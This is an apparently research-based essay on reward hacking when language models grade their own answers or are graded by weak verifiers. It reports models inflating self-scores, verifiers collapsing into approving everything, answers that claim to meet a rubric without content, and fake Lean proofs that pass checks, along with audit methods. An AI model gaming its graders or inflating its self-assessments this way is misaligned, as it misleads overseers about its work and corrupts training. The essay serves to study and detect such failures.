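Their Lemma 1 covers a more general agent that acts repeatedly for rewards between 0 and 1. It rests on these assumptions:

- Some action w always brings the maximum reward of 1.
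- Actions that affect the reward only by doing the task bring at most r on average, where r is below 1.
- The agent can choose w in every situation.

Suppose the agent discounts each later reward by a factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. Choosing w every time gives a total reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no behaviour can give more. Doing the task once and then acting optimally gives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 − r, so always choosing w is better by at least that much for any γ in this range. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the totals are 10 and 9.7.

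In the self-grading problem, w is any answer with a self-score of 1. The lemma therefore predicts inflated self-scores, but not bad answers. A brilliant answer and a nonsensical one both earn 1, so the reward makes answers neither better nor worse. Any change in answer quality has to come from side effects of training.

### The same self-score, with and without control of the reward

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three training conditions:

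- Control: the model only answers, and the reward comes from an external check.
- Honest: the model also gives a self-score, but the reward ignores it and still comes from the external check.
- Selfgrade: the self-score is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between their self-scores points to the reward as the cause.

On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Inflation, the average self-score minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest. On the other two tasks, inflation under Honest was close to zero or negative.

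For summarisation, "accuracy" means ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. If a model gives itself 0.75 for a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.20, that counts as inflation of 0.55, even if a reader would find 0.75 fair. The Honest result may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two scales as much as overconfidence. Comparing the conditions gives better evidence because both use ROUGE. The comparison suggests that control of the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation.

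Inflation under Selfgrade was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. A simpler explanation is that once self-scores are close to 1, inflation is roughly 1 minus accuracy, so it is largest where accuracy is lowest.

Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at about 0.75 while it inflated its self-scores. Selfgrade gives no extra reward for a correct answer, so Mistral probably just kept its existing ability. Africa and Ting instead think that capable models may treat the task and the self-score as separate sources of reward.

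The experiment is small, with 500 rounds of training over 100 examples per task, and larger models may behave differently. It also tests only the immediate incentive. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands how people use its self-scores, for instance to decide whether to deploy it, might inflate them even when they don't affect the reward.

### A checker that learns to say yes

In Soft-SVeRL, the model chooses its reward less openly. Dash and colleagues at Cohere had one model answer a request and then check the answer, in separate calls, against a list of requirements. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of requirements that the model marks as met. Suppose a user asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". If the model marks every requirement as met except the ban on "travel", the response earns 2/3.

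The experiments used Command R7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and measured progress with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The program's results were not used in the reward, so they provide an independent measure of whether the model's responses met the requirements.

When the verifier is a separate, fixed model, the generator can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier already approves of. When the same parameters do both jobs, the model can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient verifier. Suppose the model's responses meet half of the requirements, and it approves 90% of the met requirements and 30% of the unmet ones. The average reward is 0.60. If the model learns to meet 70% of the requirements, the reward rises to 0.72. If it instead starts approving 60% of the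 unmet ones, the reward rises to 0.75 even though the responses are no better.

Dash and colleagues call the end point always-yes collapse, where the verifier approves nearly everything, so every response gets nearly the same reward and the generator has nothing left to learn from. When they trained the model without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, which they describe as consistent with always-yes collapse. Counting how often the verifier approved responses known to be wrong would make the diagnosis firmer.

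Another reason they give to expect trouble is that the verifier shares the generator's habits. The verifier may be most overconfident on the responses the generator is most likely to produce. Good calibration on a fixed test set would then be little reassurance, because training relies on verdicts about the model's current responses.

Dash and colleagues' account of the incentive doesn't fully explain how the verifier becomes lenient. An ordinary GRPO update treats each verdict as a fixed number, and raising every score in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. The verifier must therefore become lenient either through side effects on the shared parameters or because training also rewards the verdicts themselves. They say only that the run optimised both roles jointly on the verifier's own reward, which fits either explanation.

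### How far the safeguards helped

Soft-SVeRL adds several safeguards to this basic scheme:

- Repeated votes: the model checks each requirement several times, and the reward depends on the share of yes votes.
- Labelled examples: the model also trains as a verifier on responses for which the correct verdicts are known.
- Replay: it trains as a verifier on its own recent responses, with its own votes as labels. With three votes, a requirement counts as met only if all three are yes, and as unmet if at most one is.
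- A penalty on approval: training lowers the chance of a yes on any requirement that got at least one yes vote in a response that failed the check overall.

The table compares these versions with training on verdicts from other verifiers.

| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
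| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same with replay added | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same with eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |

With all the safeguards, the model gained about three points, compared with eight to ten with a larger outside verifier. The safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, so it isn't clear that they would have stayed stable until step 400. The contribution of each safeguard is also uncertain, because each addition changed the score by less than one point, while the sampling error of a single score on 541 prompts is nearly two.

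Some of the safeguards depend on the verifier more than others. If the verifier approved everything, replay would label every requirement as met, and the penalty would have no failed responses to act on. Only the labelled examples would still counter leniency, because their labels come from outside the loop. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such labels.

The fixed copy of the starting model neither helped nor harmed. It couldn't become more lenient, but it was apparently too weak a judge to improve the generator. The safeguarded model did better after fewer steps, perhaps because training on the labelled examples made its checks more accurate. Training a separate verifier on the same labels would show whether sharing the parameters helped.

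### Matching a grade and setting one

Both experiments reward the generator for rating its own answers highly. The agreement rewards in RLCR and DeepSeekMath-V2 instead compare the self-score with a grade from another source. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of passing and the generator raises its self-score from 0.7 to 1. If the self-score is the reward, the generator gains 0.30. Under RLCR's squared penalty, it loses 0.09 on average. A linear agreement reward encourages the generator to round its self-score down as well as up, so it doesn't reward inflation in itself.

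It matters whether changing the self-score can change the grade. The common formula for the reward is a × g + b × A(s, g), where g is the grade, s is the self-score and A measures their agreement. If the self-score replaces the grade, agreement is always perfect and the second term becomes a constant. The first term becomes a × s, which directly rewards the model for inflating its self-score.

The separation is possible with one model. V1 uses a single model for both roles, but its rewards come from test cases, so the checker gets no reward for being lenient. The shared weights can still cause other kinds of collapse.

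### Graders that are only partly separate

Many graders fall between an answer key and the generator's own judgement. DeepSeek's generator, for example, starts each round of training from its verifier's weights. A generator can benefit from such a grader's mistakes either by finding bad answers that the grader approves or by changing the grader through its own training.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) measured the two effects separately in a model that both generates images and judges whether they match the prompt. The judge used the weights being trained in one version and a frozen copy of them in the other. GenEval and DPG-Bench are independent tests of how well images match their prompts.

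| Measure | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval score | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench score | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Judge's AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images | stayed at 0.81 | fell to 0.63 |

Most of the loss occurred even with the frozen judge, because the generator had learned to produce images that the judge scored too highly. These images were coherent but had the wrong content, such as a van when the prompt specified a truck. Sharing the weights increased the loss by also damaging the judge. The training procedure blocked any direct path from the reward to the judge's weights, so side effects alone can corrupt a shared grader. That makes the same explanation more plausible for Soft-SVeRL.

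A frozen judge also goes out of date as the generator changes. The correlation between its scores and an independent panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and less each time. The remedy that worked was to freeze the judge after a short warm-up and have the panel score about one image in sixteen.

Language models show the same weakness even when the judge doesn't change. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B solve grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. An untrained copy of the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

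Unrelated judges also accepted more wrong answers. A Llama model's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. A grader from another company, with different weights, can therefore share enough of the generator's weaknesses to approve the same errors. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the inflation disappeared.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy leaves room for a larger gap. When the model could reason, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on problems that the generator usually gets wrong.

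Zhou's most useful result is that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers when it has to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It then accepted 1.2% of them, even with the generator's answer in view, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. When the reward came from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer, there was no inflation, but accuracy didn't improve either. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing to a solution first made a weak judge slightly worse.

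Evidence on shared training is less direct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as checkers without training them further. Using a model to filter answers helped least when it checked its own answers and most when it checked those from another model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. The researchers measured how similar the models' outputs were, not how much training data they shared, but shared data is one likely source of that similarity.

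A partly separate grader, then, removes the direct reward for inflating a self-score but doesn't make the grade reliable.

### Self-rewarding methods that report gains

Some self-judging systems do improve. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a method also known as RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward) to train Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 7 × 3 − 2. A copy of the same model judged the solutions without an answer key. Performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as when a formal checker supplied the reward.

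This success depended on several choices. The judge was a fixed copy, so training couldn't make it more lenient, and it saw only the final answer, without any argument that might sway it. The wording of its instructions was also crucial. Simonds and colleagues tried four versions, and the generator learned to exploit all but the most explicit one. They found the exploits by comparing the judge's verdicts with a formal checker, so correct labels still influenced the reward through the choice of instructions.

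The tasks were also favourable because their answers are easier to check than to find. Checking a Countdown solution takes a line or two of arithmetic, while finding one can take a long search, and one can check an integral by differentiating it. On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted about one in ten wrong answers and rejected about one in ten correct ones, yet the generator still improved.

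On the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, the self-judged model scored 43%, a reported improvement of 8%. GPT-4o scored 42%, a difference of less than one problem on the 20-problem exam. A stronger generator rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as its judge, which shows that a judge can help improve a model that solves more problems than the judge does. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of its instructions.

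*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports a similar result on open-ended questions in medicine and science. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved nearly as much when it judged its own answers as when models with up to 30 billion parameters judged them. In Soft-SVeRL, by contrast, the generator learned nothing when a fixed copy of itself was the judge. The tasks and reward methods differ, so self-judging can't be assumed to work, or to fail, on a new task.

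In the Integration Bee experiment, the self-judged model eventually stopped improving. Simonds and colleagues think the fixed judge limited it and suggest training the judge and generator together. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *URPO*. Their model ranks its own responses to open-ended requests, and the resulting scores become the reward. It scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for a model trained with a separate reward model, and averaged three points higher on mathematics.

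URPO trained its judge with outside feedback throughout. For the first 100 steps, the model trained only on mathematics and programming problems that a program could check and on responses already ranked by preference, so that it learned to judge before its own scores were used as rewards. Every later batch mixed both kinds of data with requests for which the model graded its own responses.

The judge needed the ranked responses to score well. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better response, it scored 62.4 when trained without them, little better than the untrained model's 57.2. It scored 84.7 when trained with the ranked responses and self-graded requests but no checkable problems. The paper's headline score of 85.2 comes from a version trained without self-graded requests, so it is evidence that the outside data helped, not that self-grading did.

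## How agreement with the grader can rise while correctness falls

A generator can predict every grade correctly while its self-scores become less reliable indicators of whether its proofs are valid. Suppose a verifier grades 100 proofs. It accepts 60, of which 45 are valid, and rejects 40, all invalid. The generator predicts every grade, giving itself 1 for each accepted proof and 0 for each rejected one. After more training, the verifier accepts 90 proofs, but still only 45 of them are valid, and the generator again predicts every grade.

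| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs | 60 | 90 |
| Valid proofs, all of them accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Brier score of self-scores against grades | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score of self-scores against truth | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| AUROC of self-scores against truth | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Average reward under RLCR's formula | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The agreement reward is at its maximum both times, so it does not reflect the change. The total reward rises by half because the quality reward counts 30 more flawed proofs as successes. If the generator recognised the 45 flawed proofs that the verifier accepts and gave them 0, its average reward would fall from 0.90 to 0.45.

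The number of valid proofs can also fall. Let p be the share of proofs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted proofs that are flawed. If the verifier never rejects a valid proof, the share of valid proofs is p(1 − q). In the example, p rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and q from 0.25 to 0.50, so the share of valid proofs stays at 0.45. If q had risen to 0.60 instead, that share would have fallen to 0.36, while the generator's reward would still have risen.

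### Blind spots in a fixed grader

The grader doesn't have to change for this to happen. If it accepts some kinds of flawed answer from the start, training can make those answers more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call a wrong answer that the grader accepts a hack. They derive two pressures on the share of hacks among accepted answers:

- Hack bias: training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the push gets stronger as they become more common.
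- Leakage: a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers. It can work in the opposite direction too, and may then outweigh the bias.

Whether correctness rises or falls can therefore depend on the share of accepted answers that are hacks at the start. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%.

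Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the exploit unusually easy to find, and the model had practised it before reinforcement learning began.

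There is a proof that nobody can detect this failure from the training record alone, however complete the record is. The prompts, answers, grades and model parameters would be the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were hacks, because correctness affects the record only through the grades. The same is true of self-scores trained on those grades. But the proof covers every possible assignment of correctness to the accepted answers, and a person who reads the answers can rule many of those out using knowledge that isn't in the record.

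### Experiments that tracked the true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score of every answer, which nobody can do for most open-ended tasks. The model cites some of ten features of a situation to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action. The program works out exactly which features determined each decision, so it can score the explanation for including those features and leaving out the rest.

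One training grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowers that score, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one late explanation it named eight features when three were responsible. On policies the model had not trained on, the grader's average score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Models trained on the exact score reached a true score of about 0.87. In ten repeats with other software and models, training with this grader always gave worse results than training on the exact score, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.2, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

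More realistic experiments show the same divergence, though most use a stronger model to judge correctness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared a trained mathematics verifier with GPT-4o during reinforcement learning. The verifier had done well on fixed test sets, but after about 450 iterations its scores diverged from GPT-4o's, which then dropped steeply. Formal proof checkers can also have loopholes. The model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) learned to write fake proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that passed the existing evaluation. The developers found the problem by inspecting an odd result, then added stricter checks and resumed training from an earlier step.

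In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two judges from different companies grade a medical model every 20 steps. Both used a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, but only the cheaper judge supplied rewards. The scores it gave climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. They point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's scores by a constant amount, so it could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change.

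Changing the target by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step helped somewhat, since it gave the model less opportunity to exploit any one criterion. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with this change, up from 50.4% without it. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with almost 22 without the change.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at each checkpoint and measured the share that a panel of three other models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better grader greatly reduces false credit but probably doesn't eliminate it.

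None of these experiments trained the model to predict its grades, so what would happen to self-scores has to be inferred, but the inference is simple. A generator that had learned to predict the weak judge would also have learned to give credit where the judge wrongly gave it.

### Retraining on labels the grader helped to produce

Retraining the grader on recent answers is the natural response to drift, and it works if the labels come from a source other than the grader. It is risky when the grader produces the labels itself, as in the last rounds of training in DeepSeekMath-V2, where Shao and colleagues replaced expert labelling with an automatic procedure.

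In a simplified version of such a procedure, the grader analyses each proof 16 times and labels it invalid if any analysis finds a flaw, and valid otherwise. The table shows how often a flawed proof gets the wrong label.

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Flawed proofs labelled valid |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.2% | 97% |

When one analysis in ten finds a flaw, most labels are correct, and training makes the next grader more likely to find it. When only one in a hundred finds it, a grader that always accepts the proof matches the label 85% of the time, and one that always rejects it matches 15% of the time. Training therefore makes the next grader less likely to find the flaw. If the chance of an analysis finding it drops to 0.2%, the following round labels 97% of these flawed proofs as valid. Meanwhile, the generator gets full reward for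 them and writes more. In this example, retraining makes the grader better at finding flaws that more than about 4% of analyses catch, and worse at finding those caught less often.

That could explain why the evidence is mixed. When Chen and Pan repeatedly updated their image judge on its own labels, its peak agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Dash and colleagues likewise found that retraining their verifier, partly on its own labels, did not fully stop it from drifting towards always answering yes. In *CoVerRL*, by contrast, a verifier trained on noisy labels from majority votes became more accurate, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct.

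Most rewards can be correct even when most majority labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of rewards were. If the true answer is 12 and the majority answer is 15, an output of 9 correctly gets a reward of 0 because it matches neither. The errors are concentrated in the outputs that match the wrong majority answer, and training reinforces those outputs. In another majority-vote run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In one study from their survey, outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random.

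### Answers that talk the grader round

Some answers get higher grades because they contain favourable descriptions of themselves. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed this in *OPD Before RL*, where a language model, Qwen3-32B, graded answers to science questions against a rubric. They first trained the generator to imitate answers from a larger model, which had been given the rubric and told to maximise its score. They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B's scores.

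The answers increasingly claimed to meet the rubric without supplying the content. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The answer stated that the derivation was complete, factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave only 0.65 to another model's answer that contained formulas.

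To measure the effect, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched 4,096 responses from step 600 for words and phrases that mention the rubric or claim correctness. The search flagged 3,082 responses (75.2%). The same judge then regraded the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. A final check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer. The mean score over all the responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and nearly all the drop came from the new instructions.

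The judge could evidently recognise most of the empty answers once it had to look for evidence, so changing its instructions can at least partly fix the failure. The figure of 0.404 is still only an estimate of quality, because unflagged responses kept their original scores and the stricter instructions may also have led the judge to mark down some sound answers. A model trained by a different method scored 0.894 before regrading and 0.889 after, but the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the stricter judge treats good answers.

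The problem also occurred in a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score. The generator learned to write outlines such as "Discuss the performance implications" instead of explanations. Regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the reward exploitable by adding a bonus of 0.5 to answers that contained self-praise. On an instruction-following task, the model began exploiting this bonus at around step 478, compared with step 116 for a bonus on particular words. Self-praise was at first less common in successful answers, which probably delayed the model's discovery of the bonus. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 36.1 when trained with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 when trained without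 it and 42.8 before training.

These claims are a kind of self-assessment that the grader can read. A separate self-score could sway a grader in the same way, which is a good reason to hide it, as Self-Evaluation Elicitation does. But the grader would still see any claims in the answer itself.

### Agreement without truth in peer prediction

Economists found a similar problem with peer prediction, which pays people for honest reports that nobody can check, such as opinions on the quality of an essay. Each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, explain that honesty is an equilibrium in the standard scheme because nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But there may also be equilibria where everyone gives the same fixed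 report regardless of what they think, and the honest equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest expected payment.

A simple version gives two reviewers a reward of 1 whenever they agree on whether a proof is valid. Suppose half of the proofs are valid and each reviewer independently judges 80% of them correctly. Honest reviewers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Reviewers who always say "valid" agree every time, but their reports contain no information about the proofs.

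Longer chains of forecasters have the same weakness. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that if each forecaster expects later ones to repeat an uninformative report, repeating it is the best choice. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that this kind of uninformative agreement can be stable. It considers people who perceive many degrees of quality but can report only "high" or "low", and are paid for agreement. Under plausible conditions, if people slightly shift their threshold for reporting "high", each person can earn more by shifting further, until everyone gives the same report.

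The analogy with a trained grader is only partial. A fixed grader is not rewarded for matching the generator and never adjusts its grades to match. The generator's best policy is to predict those grades, and its predictions then contain as much information about the truth as the grades do. The generator also receives a quality reward, which peer prediction lacks, so agreement on "valid" is rewarded more than agreement on "invalid".

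The comparison is closer when both models learn from each other. In the systems studied in *False Frontiers* (2026), one model writes questions with presumed answers from source documents, a second learns to answer them, and the first is rewarded based on the second's performance. As the two models came to share errors, the reward rose along with their agreement on wrong answers. Having the same underlying model check each question only partly reduced this false agreement. Another remedy was to score each question with solvers that had never trained on presumed answers from the same document, so an error learned from that document could not directly earn a reward.

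Peer prediction also offers a partial fix. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and Frongillo, 2016) uses reports on many tasks to set a payment that is always higher for honesty than for an uninformed strategy. In the simplest case, the payment is the rate at which reports agree on the same task minus the rate at which they agree across different tasks. Always saying "valid" then earns 1 − 1 = 0.

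For the 100 proofs, this measure falls from 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 to 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. It falls only because the grades are less varied, and would fall just as far if all 90 accepted proofs were valid. If the verifier kept accepting 60 proofs while the number of valid ones among them fell from 45 to zero, the measure would stay at 0.48. It can therefore detect reports that have become uninformative, but not reports that are wrong in the same way.

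### Checks that use outside evidence

Since the grades can't reveal their own errors, a useful check has to bring in information from outside the training loop.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh expert labels on answers with high grades and high self-scores | Errors that the grader accepts and the generator endorses | Correct answers that the grader rejects |
| A grader from another model family | Errors peculiar to the training grader | Errors that both graders make |
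| Planted errors | Known kinds of flaw that the grader lets through | Flaws that nobody thought to plant |
| Calibration to the truth at each training stage | When drift begins and how fast it grows | The cause of the drift |
| Self-scores against truth among answers with the same grade | Whether the self-score adds anything to the grade | Whether self-scores are too high or too low overall |

Expert labels give the most direct evidence. The experts should not see the grade or the self-score. If they examined 30 of the accepted proofs in the example, they would find about 7 or 8 flawed ones early on and about 15 later. Rarer errors need more labels, because if 5% of accepted proofs are flawed, a sample of 30 contains no flawed proofs about one time in five. Labels can also improve training. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used them to make audited hacks less probable without slowing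 the growth in acceptance. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to raise correctness on test prompts from 2.2% to 95.2%.

A second grader costs less, but its errors are likely to be correlated with the first one's. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The two agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, which suggests that they rely on similar features of the text. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong graders make much the same errors, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part. It may also help to change what the second grader is asked. In their experiments, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the untrained one, even when a strong grader had supplied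 the rewards. The rubric had left out important qualities such as conciseness and factual accuracy.

Testing a grader on planted errors can show that it is weak before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with known faults, including padding and missing reasons, and counted how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. The table lists this error rate next to the true score after training, which was 0.73 at the start. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two separate runs.

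| Training grader | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scoring | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Language-model judge | 9% | 0.87 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 13% | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the features are sufficient | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

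A grader's error rate only partly indicates how much damage it will do. The grader in the last row could not distinguish good explanations from bad, but it did less damage than the grader in the row above because nearly every answer soon earned the same reward, which left training almost nothing to reinforce. The language-model judge passed the audit and did no measurable harm, but this was a single run.

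A fixed set of planted errors also goes out of date, as the fixed test images did in Chen and Pan's experiment. A better version would plant errors in the generator's current answers, including some the grader is known to miss. If the self-score falls when the grade doesn't, the generator can detect some errors that the grader misses.

Repeated measurement matters because a final score can miss an earlier peak. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. In four runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97. Moya and colleagues' proof implies that no such signal can be reliable in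 general, so this one is better suited to deciding when to collect labels than to replacing them.

Drift can occur without any training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had a model revise its solutions using feedback from an untrained verifier. The verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. They therefore plot the share of accepted solutions that are correct against the share accepted so far. A developer who uses self-scores to decide when to stop revising would need the same plot. Their remedy again uses outside information. They show a copy of the verifier the reference solution and train the original to imitate the copy's feedback. After this training, the solutions the verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct at the same acceptance rate.

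Comparing answers with the same grade is the most specific test of self-assessment. In the example, all 90 accepted proofs have a self-score of 1, the same as their grade, so the self-scores can't separate the 45 valid proofs from the 45 flawed ones, and the AUROC within the group is 0.5. If the valid proofs had self-scores of 0.9 and the flawed ones 0.7, the AUROC would be 1, although the agreement reward would be lower.

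A positive result can mislead when the grader is inconsistent. Suppose the grader passes sound proofs 95% of the time and shaky ones 50%, and the generator has learned these two rates. Among the proofs that happened to pass, its self-scores would still separate sound from shaky, even though it had learned only the grader's pass rates. To rule this out, one can grade each proof many times and compare only proofs with the same average grade. If sound proofs still get higher self-scores, those scores contain information about correctness that the grades don't.
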